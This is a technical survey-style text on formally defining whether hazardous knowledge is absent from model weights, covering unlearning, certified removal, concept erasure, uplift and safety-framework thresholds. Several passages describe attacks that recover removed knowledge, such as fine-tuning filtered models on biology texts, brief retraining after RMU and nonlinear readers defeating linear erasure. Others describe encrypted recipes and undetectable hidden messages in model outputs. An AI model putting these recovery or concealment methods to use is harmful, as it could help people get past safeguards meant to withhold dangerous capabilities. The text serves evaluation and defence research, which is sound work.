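Bounded absence keeps only part of the protection that the data processing inequality gave. Suppose that Y is absent from the weights with a budget of t steps, and let O be anything that someone computes from the weights in s steps. Then Y is absent from O with a budget of t − s steps, for the same Z and δ. Otherwise, an adversary could compute O and attack it successfully within t steps in total. But the guarantee does not apply if someone with more computation spends more than t steps on the weights and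 publishes the result, as when somebody factors N and posts the factors for everyone else to look up.

Finally, the definition compares the adversary with a blind guess, not with someone who has Z but lacks the model. If an adversary can work out the answer from Z alone with little computation, no model can meet the definition, even one that contains no knowledge of the answer.

In *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) apply similar games to AI systems. Their adversary has limited computation, may see the model or tamper with its training data, and wins by making the system produce an unacceptable result. They measure how far the adversary's success rate exceeds the failure rate the system is allowed without an attack.

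Villa and colleagues also prove that an image classifier could not tell cats from dogs if it had to keep every item in its training data secret. Secrecy here means that an adversary who chooses all the items but one, along with two candidates for the last, must not be able to tell from the trained model which candidate was used. If swapping the label on any one training picture makes no detectable difference, then swapping all the labels one at a time makes almost none, so the model labels cats the same way whether they were labeled cats or dogs in training. This argument requires each item's effect to be tiny compared with one divided by the number of items, so a classifier can still learn under a weaker privacy guarantee. Limiting the adversary's computation does not help, because showing a classifier a picture takes very little computation. Bounded absence avoids the problem by protecting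 a named target instead of every item.

### Information that a limited observer can use

Bounded absence is a yes-or-no property. Two recent theories instead measure how much information an observer with limited computation can extract from data, but both measures violate some of the rules that ordinary information obeys.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, limit the observer to a family of prediction methods, V. Each method f takes an observation x and returns a probability for every possible y. It can also make a prediction with no observation, written ∅. The uncertainty that remains is that of the best method in the family:

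H_V(Y|X) = min over f in V of E[log₂ 1/f[x](y)],

where E stands for the average. The predictive V-information from X to Y is the reduction in this uncertainty:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X).

If V contains every possible method, the measure equals ordinary mutual information. V must allow the observer to ignore x so that the measure is never negative.

Computation can create usable information, as measured by V-information. Suppose an observer wants to sort intercepted messages by subject and has only the usual tools for analysing language. Encrypted messages give this observer almost no usable information, but the same messages give plenty after decryption. Decryption does not change the ordinary mutual information, because an unlimited observer could have decrypted the messages already. The data processing inequality therefore fails for V-information.

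The result depends heavily on the choice of V. Let X be two independent bits, let Y be their exclusive-or, and let V contain only methods that score each bit separately and add the scores. No such method predicts Y better than even odds, so the V-information is zero. It rises to 1 if X is replaced with a single bit that records whether the original two differ. An auditor who applied this V to the original bits would conclude that Y is absent, although anyone can find it by comparing them. Simple linear probes failed in a similar way on hazardous biology after RMU. A safety claim requires V to include every method the adversary could run within the budget.

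Xu and colleagues argue that their measure is also easier to estimate than mutual information, and they prove a limit on the estimation error. The first part of the limit depends on how complicated the family is. The second shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, but it stays large here because each sample is a complete training run in a world with a known answer. If every method gives each answer at least about a 2% chance, then after a thousand training runs the second part is still about 0.69 nats at 95% confidence. That equals 1 bit, which is all the information a yes-or-no target can hold. The limit is a worst case and real errors would probably be smaller, but guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 bits would take around 10 million runs. If the family contained every program an adversary could run, the first part would be large too.

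Finzi and colleagues limit the observer's running time instead. For a random string X, they look for the program P that minimizes

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

among all programs that run within a time limit T. Here |P| is the length of the program in bits, and P(X) is the probability that it gives to the string. The second term, for the best program, is the time-bounded entropy H_T(X). It measures how random the string looks to an observer with that much time. The length of the program is what they call "epiplexity", the amount of structure that such an observer can find.

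Their clearest result concerns pseudorandom generators. These are programs that stretch a short random seed of k bits into a string of n bits that no polynomial-time test can tell from coin tosses, except by a negligible margin ε. One way to build one is to encrypt the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key. The ordinary entropy of the output is at most k, since the seed determines everything. But Finzi and colleagues prove that its time-bounded entropy for polynomial-time observers lies between

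n − 2 − nε and n + c,

where c is a small constant. If a seed of 256 bits produces a string of a million bits, the ordinary entropy is at most 256 bits, while the time-bounded entropy is about a million. The reason is that a fast program that predicted the string any better would itself be a test that tells it from coin tosses. The theorem assumes that such generators exist. Most cryptographers believe that they do, but nobody has proved it.

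The order in which someone learns things also matters when their time is limited. Ordinary entropy gives the same total whether two primes come before or after their product. But an observer with limited time can easily predict the product after seeing the primes, while the reverse is hard. Finzi and colleagues prove that such a gap exists if one-way permutations exist, which are reversible rules that are easy to apply but hard to undo.

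They also found such a gap in practice. Rule 30 is a simple rule for updating a row of black and white cells, in which each cell's new colour depends on its old colour and those of its two neighbours. Researchers believe it is hard to run backwards. The team trained language-model networks to predict the result of eight updates from the starting row, and they reached the theoretical minimum error. When the networks had to predict the starting row from the result, their error stayed above the minimum.

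Time-bounded entropy, however, does not work well for a single fact. It is calculated using the program with the smallest total of length and remaining surprise. Compared with always giving even odds, reading a yes-or-no answer out of the weights reduces surprise by at most 1 bit, but the program that does so is almost certainly more than 1 bit longer. The even-odds program is therefore used, and the answer looks random even if it is easy to extract. Finzi and colleagues intend their measure for whole datasets, where a long program can reduce surprise by many times its own length. A success rate within a stated budget does not have this problem.

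### Representations that keep their whole input

Researchers who study how language models represent grammar ran into the same limits of mutual information. They often train a probe to predict a property, such as whether a word is a noun, from a model's hidden states. If the probe predicts the property accurately, they conclude that the hidden states contain this information.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda et al., 2020) points out a problem with this conclusion. If every sentence leads to different hidden states, then the sentence and its states determine each other, so they have the same mutual information with any grammatical property. This would also be true of an untrained network with random weights, as long as it gave different sentences different states, so mutual information can't show that the model learned any grammar. Pimentel and colleagues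 conclude that the field needs a formal definition of "ease of extraction".

*A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) offers a definition that limits how many examples the observer has seen. With very few examples, the hidden states of BERT, a widely used language model, gave the observer less usable information than a simple table of frequencies. A lack of data can therefore limit an observer as much as a lack of computation. The definition of bounded absence includes an adversary's labelled examples in Z.

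Pimentel and colleagues assumed that hidden states are unique. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved this for the design that most current language models use. For any two different prompts, the squared distance between their hidden states at the last position is a very smooth function of the weights. A function this smooth is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. It is not zero everywhere, because some weights can be shown to give the two prompts different states. Random starting weights therefore have probability zero of giving them the same state, and training by gradient descent does not change this. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues also made billions of comparisons across six models and found no two prompts with the same state.

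The proof treats hidden states as numbers with unlimited precision, and Nikolaou and colleagues note that rounding can produce collisions. GPT-2 Small, an early language model, represents the last position with 768 numbers, which at 16 bits each can take at most 2¹²²⁸⁸ combinations of values. The model accepts about 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ full-length prompts, so some must share a state, though nearly all full-length prompts would be gibberish.

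How easily someone can recover the prompt depends on which states they have. With the states for every position, Nikolaou and colleagues recover it one token at a time. They try each token in the vocabulary at the first position until the state matches, then move to the next position. For 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, this takes at most 5 million trials, although there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts. The state at the last position alone also determines the prompt, but they leave an efficient method for that case to future work. The mutual information with the prompt is the same in both cases, but the computation needed to recover the prompt is very different.

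Later papers draw the same distinction. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes recovery as a problem with one correct answer, where the only difficulty is computing it. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) counts a model as invertible if one can find a way to invert it in practice.

These results are about prompts and hidden states. They do not imply that a model's weights determine its training data, and the weights are too small to hold most of that data.

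### Expensive and cheap inferences

Bounded absence gives sensible results for the secret prime. If a model stores only N, and factoring N takes more than t steps, the prime is absent. If a model stores the prime itself, the prime is present because an adversary can read it out in few steps. Mutual information can't distinguish these two models, whether or not one conditions on N. Similarly, a mutation that someone could find only by an enormous simulation is absent from a model that encodes only the physics, but present in one that outputs the mutation directly.

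The definition also handles cases in between. Suppose the weights narrow the prime down to a million candidates without storing it. A computer can divide N by each candidate in a few seconds at most, so the definition counts the prime as present at any realistic budget. It doesn't require deciding whether the model "really" stores the prime or only helps someone find it.

A limit on computation does not by itself defeat the general argument that a useful model can't meet a definition of absence. It can undermine the proof that weights leak what benign facts reveal, because that proof relies on the chain rule, which the results of Finzi and colleagues show can fail for limited observers. But the simpler argument from wrong answers does not need the chain rule.

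Suppose that an adversary needs s steps to read the list of benign facts out of the model, and let e be the probability that the list contains at least one error. Let a be the success rate of the best program that guesses the target from a correct list in the remaining t − s steps. With a time limit and a permitted margin δ, the earlier rule becomes

δ ≥ a − e − p.

If nobody can infer the target from the benign facts within the budget, as in the prime example, a is close to p and the condition is easy to meet. If the inference takes little computation, a is as high as it would be for an unlimited adversary, so the limit on computation doesn't help the developer.

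Working out the WHO's founding year from its 75th anniversary takes one subtraction, the exclusive-or takes one comparison, and the majority vote of the hundred clues takes about a hundred additions. With the accuracies assumed earlier, the adversary beats a blind guess by 32 percentage points with the exclusive-or and by 34 with the clues. By the rule of thumb that Finzi and colleagues use, a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion operations to process one token, so a limit low enough to prevent a hundred additions would also be too low to run the model on a single question.

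A limit on computation therefore answers only the objection about inferences that take a lot of computation. How much this helps with real hazards depends on how people would infer them. Toxic formulas that follow from school chemistry are probably closer to the example of the hundred clues. A fact that takes months of simulation to infer would be closer to the example of the prime. For facts that someone can learn only in a laboratory, counting computing steps may be the wrong way to limit the adversary, because the adversary mainly lacks measurements.

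### A fact in encrypted form

Suppose the weights contain a one-paragraph hazardous recipe, encrypted with a random 128-bit key. An unlimited adversary would try every key and keep the one that produces readable English. Shannon calculates how much text this takes by dividing the uncertainty about the key by the redundancy of each letter. With his figure for English, about 55 letters are enough. The paragraph is longer than that, so the weights determine the recipe, and it is fully present under the zero-information definition.

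An adversary who tested a billion billion keys a second would need about five trillion years to try half of them. If no faster method exists and Z does not include the key, the recipe is absent at any realistic computing budget. The assumption that no faster method exists needs caution, because Shannon's substitution cipher also had far too many keys to try, yet it could be broken without trying them all.

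Encryption can rely on the same assumption as the factoring case. Blum and Goldwasser designed a scheme in which no polynomial-time eavesdropper can learn anything about a message unless factoring is easy. If a developer encrypted the recipe with this scheme, a fast factoring method would make both the recipe and the secret prime count as present.

If no copy of the key survives, it seems reasonable to call the recipe absent, since nobody can use it. If an employee has kept a copy of the key, the recipe is present for that employee and absent for everyone else, although they all have the same weights. Anyone who claims bounded absence therefore has to state whose knowledge Z describes. If a developer says only that outside testers could not recover the recipe, someone inside the company might still be able to.

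An audit of the model's answers might not reveal the arrangement either. Villa and colleagues discuss an earlier proof that, under certain assumptions about hard problems, someone can build a model whose answers contain hidden messages. No efficient filter can detect these messages, but a reader with an ability the filter lacks can extract them.

Ordinary training is unlikely to encrypt anything so well. Unlearning that only hides facts is more like encryption with an easily found key. After RMU, for example, the key was a short run of retraining on some of the removed dates. An adversary who had none of those dates, or did not think of retraining, might have found no knowledge of the dates in the model.

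A strongly encrypted recipe can stop counting as absent without any change to the model. If the key appears on the internet, Z grows by 128 bits, and decrypting the recipe takes a fraction of a second.

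## Comparing the model with a baseline

Limiting the adversary's computation doesn't help when one subtraction leads from a benign fact to the target. The main alternative is to keep the unlimited adversary but stop demanding that the weights reveal nothing. The developer instead compares the model with a baseline, and the obvious one is the retained data, R. The target Y is then absent relative to R if

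I(W;Y|R) = 0.

The left-hand side is the number of bits about Y that the weights would add for someone who already had all of R and unlimited computation. If it is zero, the weights add no information about Y to what is in R.

### Why retraining is enough

Suppose a developer trains a model from scratch on R, and let S be the random choices made in training. The weights are a function of R and S, so

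I(W;Y|R) ≤ I(R,S;Y|R) = I(S;Y|R) = 0.

The inequality is the data processing inequality, conditioned on R. The next step holds because R adds no information once it is known, and the last step holds because S is independent of both the data and the target. The result is exactly zero.

The earlier proof for random passwords took almost the same steps but required R to have no statistical connection to Y. This proof drops that condition and holds for a model of any size trained on textbooks full of relevant chemistry, and against an adversary with any amount of computing power. Only the absolute form of the definition, I(W;Y) = 0, which Deeb and Roger use, is unachievable for useful models.

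Retraining also limits the absolute leak. By the chain rule,

I(W;Y) ≤ I(W,R;Y) = I(R;Y) + I(W;Y|R) = I(R;Y),

so the weights can't reveal more about the target than the retained data do.

The proof fails if the answer influences the random choices. Suppose a developer trains ten models on R and releases the one that does worst on questions about the hazard. The developer needs the answers to choose, so the choice can add up to log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits about them to the released weights.

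The relative definition is stricter than the absolute one in one respect. If the weights store an answer scrambled by a coin toss, and R records the result of the toss, then I(W;Y) is zero but I(W;Y|R) is one bit, so only the relative definition counts the answer as present.

Privacy research went through a similar change. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that access to a database should reveal nothing about a person that one could not learn without it, but Cynthia Dwork proved in 2006 that useful databases cannot meet this goal. Differential privacy, which replaced it, guarantees only that adding or removing one person's record hardly changes the probability of any result.

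### What the relative definition allows

If R contains both facts of the exclusive-or example, it determines the target. The weights then add no information about the target, so I(W;Y|R) = 0, even if the model has learned both facts perfectly. Anyone with that model can still ask it for both facts and compare them to find the target. As with the secret prime, a model that stated the target outright would also pass this test.

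The filtered protein models also meet the definition, because Maiwald and colleagues trained them from scratch on permitted data. They would meet it even if they had learned everything about viral mutations from those data. The definition even allows the careless filter that revealed Aidan Li's birth year, because the gap that filter left is already in R.

The baseline is unrealistic because it assumes someone who has the developer's entire training corpus and has worked out everything that follows from it. Real adversaries have and know far less. In a related argument about privacy, *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms* (2025) says that retraining is a reasonable goal only if the deleted and remaining data share little information. The usual definitions of unlearning assume this without stating it. The assumption is fair for a stranger's password but false for a toxic formula that follows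 from school chemistry.

So the relative definition supports the claim that the deleted material contributed nothing to the model when the developer made it. The model may still be able to help someone find the hazardous fact.

### Certified removal

Retraining is expensive, so Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, defined an approximation to it. Let U(W) be the model after unlearning and W′ a model retrained without the deleted data. An (ε, δ) certificate guarantees that, for every set T of possible models,

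Pr[U(W) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε Pr[W′ ∈ T] + δ,

and that the same holds with U(W) and W′ exchanged. Here δ is a small allowance for the bound to fail, not the success margin in bounded absence. Retraining itself achieves ε = δ = 0.

T can be any set of models, including the set from which a certain attack extracts the target. If the attack works on 1% of retrained models, then with ε = 1 it works on at most about 2.7% of unlearned ones, plus δ. This bound holds however much computation the attack uses. But if the attack works on every retrained model, because the target follows from R, the certificate gives no protection.

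When δ = 0, certified removal also implies that I(U(W);Y|R) is at most ε nats. This mutual information is the average log ratio between the distribution of the weights given a particular answer and their distribution averaged over all answers. Replacing the second distribution with that of retrained models cannot lower the average, and certified removal keeps every new log ratio at or below ε.

Unlearned weights can be numerically close to the retrained ones and still reveal information about the deleted data. Guo and colleagues describe a simple model in which one weight is zero unless a certain example was in the training data. If unlearning leaves this weight tiny but not zero, it still reveals that the example was there. Their method corrects the weights once to remove most of the example's influence, and uses random noise added to the training objective to hide the rest.

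Tests of this method used linear classifiers, including one that sorts photographs of scenes using features from a network trained on public images. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, that classifier could support over 10,000 deletions before it needed retraining, and each deletion took less than 1/250 of the computation retraining would require. Supporting these deletions reduced accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%. Oddly shaped handwritten digits were harder to remove than typical ones, presumably because the model had to memorize their details.

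The proofs need a convex training objective, one shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, and the objectives of neural networks are not convex. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) says that earlier certified methods mostly don't apply to neural networks for this reason. It proposes fine-tuning on the retained data with added noise. Because the fine-tuning never uses the deleted data, each noisy step can only obscure what remains of that data's influence.

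Gunn (2026), in *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, proves a limit on certificates of this kind. Suppose an unlearning method comes with a guarantee that holds for every training algorithm. Take any algorithm and alter it so that it outputs a blank model whenever a certain extra example, x, is in the data. Now compare two requests to the unlearning method:

- delete the unwanted data from the ordinary dataset, starting from the trained model;
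- delete the unwanted data and x from a dataset that includes x, starting from the blank model.

The retained data is the same whether the method starts from a trained model or a blank one, so the guarantee forces the results to be nearly indistinguishable. Since the method does as well without the trained model, it is effectively retraining. A certificate for a method that needs less computation than retraining has to rely on how the particular model was trained.

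Gunn also warns against certificates without any analysis of how good the resulting model is. Some definitions, including the one in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026), only require the unlearned model to resemble the result of some suitable procedure run on the retained data. Without a condition on usefulness, a procedure that ignores the data and outputs random weights would satisfy these definitions.

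### Removing only what the deleted data added

A certificate of closeness to a retrained model is hard to check because the retrained model usually doesn't exist. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (Xu and Strohmer, 2025) proposes a criterion that an auditor can check with only the released model and the original data. The auditor tosses a coin to choose between two pools of inputs, one with only retained data and the other with a mix of retained and unwanted data. The auditor then draws an input from the chosen pool and shows an observer only the model's output. The model achieves ε-marginal unlearning if no output changes the observer's odds between the two pools by more than a factor of e^ε.

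They also give a version in terms of mutual information. If the output carries at most μ nats about the choice of pool, the share of outputs that shift the odds by more than e^ε is at most

√(2μ) / tanh(ε/2).

With μ = 0.0001 and ε = 1, this is about 3%. They also prove that a model that meets the criterion and performs well on the retained data has roughly the same output distribution as a retrained model. The error depends partly on how the retrained model responds to the unwanted inputs.

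The information version can be very easy to satisfy. If unwanted texts make up 1% of the mixed pool, the two pools are 99% the same, and no model's output can carry more than 0.01 bits about which pool was chosen. Even a model that reproduced every unwanted text would meet that limit. The version that bounds every output is stricter, because an output that only an unwanted text can produce reveals which pool was chosen.

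Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to language models in *Forgetting-MarI*. They imagine a developer who trains a model on reports of the same event in *The Washington Post* and *The New York Times* but has permission to use only the *Post*. Marginal unlearning removes the phrasing and details found only in the *Times* and keeps the facts that both papers reported. *LoTUS* (2025) similarly uses conditional mutual information to separate a classifier's general knowledge from what it learned only from the unwanted data.

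The guarantee in *Forgetting-MarI* concerns copyright detectors, which flag a text when the model finds its words suspiciously predictable. It limits the difference between how predictable an unwanted text is after its own preceding words and how predictable it is after the words of a retained text. If the difference is zero, the retained text could explain the model's confidence. The limit is

2√2 × √I / (γ(1 − α)),

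where I is the mutual information (in nats) between the model's output and the choice of pool, α is the retained share of the text, and γ is the lowest probability that the model gives to any word of the unwanted text in either setting. Suppose the shares are equal and γ is 1%. To keep the difference below 0.1 nats per word, I must then be below about 0.00000003 nats, and ordinary text often contains words that are less probable than 1%.

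Removing only what the *Times* added seems like the right aim for copyright. But it has the same weakness as the relative definition when the target is a hazardous fact, because the method is designed to keep facts that the retained data also support.

### Telling an unlearned model from a retrained one

Brimhall, Mathew and colleagues (2025), in *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?*, keep the retrained model as the baseline but limit the adversary's computation, as bounded absence does. They define successful unlearning by a game between a developer and an adversary:

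1. The developer announces the training and unlearning algorithms, and the adversary chooses a dataset.
2. The developer trains a model on it and gives the adversary the weights.
3. The adversary chooses which data the model should forget.
4. The developer makes one model by unlearning and another by retraining without those data, then presents both in random order.
5. The adversary guesses which is which.

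Unlearning succeeds if no polynomial-time adversary guesses correctly more than half the time, except by a negligible margin. In a second version of the game, the adversary can send inputs to the two final models but can't see their weights.

Brimhall and colleagues played this game with an image classifier trained on 50,000 small pictures in ten classes. They tested three unlearning methods without guarantees and one that extends certified removal to neural networks. Their adversaries used two simple scores. The first came from a standard test of whether a model was trained on given pictures. By this score, most of the methods without guarantees left less sign of training on the deleted pictures than there was in a model retrained without them. The second score measured how far a model's answers on noisy copies of the deleted pictures differed from the original model's answers. Unlearned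 models stayed much closer to the original than retrained models did.

When the developer deleted randomly chosen pictures, the adversary was right more than 60% of the time at every number of deletions, and more often as the number grew. The adversary was right every time when the developer deleted a whole class of 5,000 pictures, and also when the developer used the certified method for 1,000 random deletions, at each of the five noise levels tested. Computing such scores takes very little work, so limiting the adversary's computation did not help these methods.

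They also prove that no deterministic unlearning method can succeed when training is random. The adversary has the original model and knows the unlearning algorithm, so it can run the algorithm and see which of the two final models matches the output. This fails only if retraining produces the same weights as unlearning. If the most likely result of retraining has probability p, the adversary wins at least 1 − p/2 of the time, and for a neural network p is practically zero.

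This rules out two of the three methods without guarantees that Brimhall and colleagues tested. It also rules out the original certified removal, which adds noise during training but none during unlearning. The result does not contradict the certificate of Guo and colleagues, which describes the distribution of models over the randomness of training and does not cover an observer who has seen the original model. Brimhall and colleagues think certified removal with a tight enough bound may be a viable alternative if the adversary does not have the original model.

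Another difficulty is that the unlearning procedure in the game receives only the model and the deleted data. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* argues that such a procedure can match the result of retraining only if the model and the deletion request together determine that result. The original model must therefore store enough about its data to distinguish the results of different requests, so making a model easy to unlearn can require it to memorize more.

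A developer can use differential privacy to pass the version of the game without weights, but the resulting model is useless. The developer adds so much noise to the model's answers that the data have almost no detectable effect, then "unlearns" by releasing the same model with fresh noise. For the adversary's advantage to be negligible, this must work for every deletion the adversary might choose, including the entire dataset. Retraining on nothing gives an untrained network, so the original model's answers must be indistinguishable from those of an untrained network. Brimhall and colleagues prove this result only for noise added to answers, and they note that it might not apply to noise added during training.

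Retraining a model without the unwanted examples always meets the definition. For nearest-neighbour classifiers, which store their training examples, deleting the unwanted ones gives exactly the retrained model. But for neural networks, limiting the adversary to polynomial time did not make it easy to meet the definition with methods that need less computation than retraining.

The game suits privacy better than hazardous knowledge. An adversary who wanted a dangerous recipe and had the original weights would have no reason to attack the unlearned model. A method could also protect the recipe from someone who has only the unlearned weights, even if an adversary in the game could tell the two models apart every time.

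### Uplift

The quantity that matters for a hazard is how much the model helps a particular adversary. With the adversary's auxiliary knowledge Z and time budget t from bounded absence, the uplift is

max Pr[A(W,Z) = Y] − max Pr[A′(Z) = Y],

where each maximum covers all programs that run for at most t steps. Bounded absence subtracts the success rate of a blind guess, whereas uplift subtracts that of the best attempt without the model. An adversary who can find the fact in a library gains nothing from a model that also contains it.

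In the table below, R and Z both include the public number N, and the encrypted recipe does not follow from R.

| What the weights hold | I(W;Y) = 0? | I(W;Y\|R) = 0? | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trace of a random password | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Both exclusive-or facts, new to the adversary | No | Yes | 0.5 |
| Both exclusive-or facts, known to the adversary | No | Yes | 0 |
| N, but not its prime factor | No | Yes | Almost 0 |
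| The prime factor itself | No | Yes | Almost 1 |
| A recipe encrypted with a lost key | No | No | Almost 0 |

Conditioning on R differs from measuring uplift in two ways. R is the developer's corpus, while Z belongs to the adversary, who may never have seen most of that corpus. Conditioning on R also allows unlimited time to work out what R implies, while uplift is measured with the same adversary budget with and without the model. The two measures therefore give different results for the prime factor.

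The disadvantage is that uplift can change while the weights stay the same. If someone posts the recipe online, every model's uplift for it falls to zero. If Z includes other companies' models, two companies could release equally dangerous models, and each could truthfully say that its own adds nothing to what the other already provides. Fixing the baseline at a past date avoids both problems.

### The wording of safety frameworks

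Developers' safety frameworks use such comparisons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, effective July 8) sets one threshold at models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain and deploy chemical or biological weapons. For these models, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm". This is close to the formula, with harm in place of a correct answer, but the passage does not specify the baseline.

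The policy is more specific about novel weapons. A model reaches that threshold if a well-resourced team could use it to do work that "would otherwise require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists". One footnote illustrates "otherwise" with a world that has "access only to the best AI models as of 2023". Another gives an example of such a team, a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs. These footnotes roughly indicate Z and the adversary's resources, but they don't give a budget in computing steps.

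OpenAI chose an earlier date for its baseline. Its "High" threshold for biology and chemistry is "meaningful counterfactual assistance (relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021)" for novices, as quoted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 revision. According to the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches this level until it has sufficiently minimized the associated risks.

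Neither company promises that the weights lack hazardous knowledge. Anthropic's recommendation covers both people who use a developer's products and people who steal the weights. Filters on a product can stop its users from reaching hazardous knowledge in the weights, but a thief can run the weights without the filters. The uplift from the weights themselves therefore matters for theft, unless the developer can show that theft is unlikely.

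The frameworks also don't specify how much uplift is too much. According to the commentary on OpenAI's revision, the threshold could refer to enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. "Significantly more likely" could also mean either a large difference in probability or a large ratio. If a model raises each person's chance of success from one in a million to one in ten thousand, the difference is only about 0.0001, but if a million people try, the expected number of successes rises from 1 to 100.

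## What can be established about a particular model

If a regulator set a target, a baseline, the adversary's resources and a maximum uplift of 5 percentage points, a developer would still have to show that a particular model stays below that maximum. Uplift and bounded absence both cover every program that runs within the budget, including those nobody has written. An auditor who sees one attack fail learns about only that program, and there are 2⁸⁰⁰ possible programs of 100 bytes.

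A successful attack is much more informative, because a single program that obtains the target within the budget more often than the claim allows shows that the claim is false. O'Brien and colleagues accept that their attacks on filtered models give only a lower bound on the worst case, and they think other attacks would probably extract more.

### The limits of testing

Even one attack's success rate is hard to measure. Bounded absence averages over possible answers and training runs, but an auditor usually has one model and one true answer, so an attack on a single fact gives only one guess. Auditors therefore test a collection of similar facts and count the correct answers. Deeb and Roger tested 157 four-option questions at a time, which gives a 95% margin of error of about 7 percentage points if the attacker is guessing blindly. With 868 questions, the margin of error is about 3 points,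 which is still too wide to support a success margin of 1 point.

Rare successes are harder to rule out. If an attack fails in all n independent trials, we can say with 95% confidence that its success rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in a million therefore takes about 3 million trials without a success.

A model can score above the 25% expected from random guessing on four-option questions without knowing the subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option gets 46% on WMDP's biology questions. They therefore dropped every question that three other language models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a version in which the model never sees the options together, and the researchers compare the probability it assigns to each answer.

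The two versions of the test sometimes gave different results. One attack, which altered the filtered models' internal signals, was surprisingly effective on the multiple-choice questions but failed on the other version. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it taught the models general tricks for multiple-choice tests. Anyone reporting a success rate therefore has to name the test as well as the attack.

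### What a proof would need

A proof could cover every program at once. This is easy when the weights contain no information about the target, as with a random password, because no amount of computation helps. But a useful model's weights usually contain some information about a target if the model's benign facts are relevant to it. The proof then has to show that extracting enough of that information takes more than t steps.

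Nobody knows how to prove, without an unproved assumption, that no fast program can recover certain facts that a large model's weights determine. If P equalled NP, meaning roughly that any answer a computer can check quickly it can also find quickly, a fast program could search for training runs that would have produced the given weights and read the facts from them. A general proof would therefore also prove that P and NP differ, a famous open problem.

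Cryptographers get around this, as Goldwasser and Micali did, by assuming that a particular problem is hard and proving that anyone who broke the encryption could solve it. Suppose the problem takes at least 2¹²⁸ steps to solve, and running an attack on the encryption 2⁴⁰ times would solve it. Each run must then take at least 2⁸⁸ steps, or the problem would be easier than assumed.

A developer who encrypts a recipe can use such a proof because the encryption is built around a hard problem. Ordinary training doesn't build such a problem into the weights, and nobody has shown that extracting virology knowledge from a language model is as hard as factoring. Assuming that the extraction is hard would assume the conclusion.

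The other option is to prove something about a much weaker adversary.

### A proof against linear readers

The clearest example concerns linear readers, which score each possible label by multiplying each number in a hidden state by a fixed coefficient and adding up the results. Belrose and colleagues (2023) prove in *LEACE* that no linear reader can predict the label better than a constant guess if and only if the average hidden state is the same for every label.

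"Better" here means a lower loss, for any loss that is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the scores, including the one developers normally use to train classifiers. The first half of the proof shows that if the average hidden state is the same for every label, a linear reader does no better than if it gave every input the same score. This is because a linear reader's average score for a label is the score it gives to that label's average hidden state, and with a convex loss, the average loss is at least as large as the loss at the average score. The second half shows that if the average hidden states differ, some linear reader can use the difference to lower its loss.

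Their method makes the averages equal by changing each hidden state x to

x − S⁻¹PS(x − μ),

where μ is the overall average. S rescales the hidden states so that they vary equally in every direction, P picks out the directions that correlate with the label, and S⁻¹ undoes the rescaling. Among all edits that combine a linear map with a shift, this one changes the hidden states least on average.

Belrose and colleagues tested it on short biographies, using hidden states from BERT. After the edit, linear classifiers could predict a person's gender only at chance level, while accuracy at predicting their profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. Removing a concept that the model relies on did much more damage. Removing information about parts of speech, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from every layer of a 7-billion-parameter model raised its prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per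 byte of text. Removing the same number of random directions left the error at 0.69.

A slightly stronger reader can defeat this protection. Suppose a hidden state holds the two facts of the exclusive-or example, each as 0 or 1. The "yes" states are (0,1) and (1,0), and the "no" states are (0,0) and (1,1). Both groups average to (½,½), so the theorem applies, but a reader that compares the two numbers still gets the answer.

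A reader who uses only a linear score, adding the two numbers and answering "yes" if the sum is above ½, is right for three of the four states. If the states are equally likely, this is 25 percentage points better than a blind guess. The theorem doesn't exclude this because the share of wrong answers is not a convex loss. A proof of linear erasure therefore does not establish bounded absence, even against adversaries this weak.

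Belrose and colleagues note a related leak, in which a second classifier recovers the removed information from the probabilities that a first classifier outputs. They also report that methods designed to stop one family of nonlinear adversaries have not worked well against other families. They conjecture that stopping nonlinear adversaries in general requires either destroying useful information or knowing in detail how the data were generated. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* likewise treats recovery by nonlinear adversaries as the main weakness of linear erasure.

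The theorem also covers only the edited hidden states. Someone with the weights can skip the edit and read the unedited hidden states.

### The recovery cost of a named method

Without a proof, researchers usually report how much computation, data or money a named method needs to recover the knowledge. This figure is only an upper bound on the minimum needed, whereas a developer who claims absence within a budget must show that the minimum is above that budget. If one method works for 1,000 dollars, a cheaper one may still exist.

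In their longest attack, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered 6.9-billion-parameter models on 24,453 biology documents in two passes. This took about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, or 0.06% of the 550 billion tokens in the models' original training. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so the attack used about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations. They acknowledge that this is not much fine-tuning in absolute terms, because anyone able to run 100 steps can easily run thousands more.

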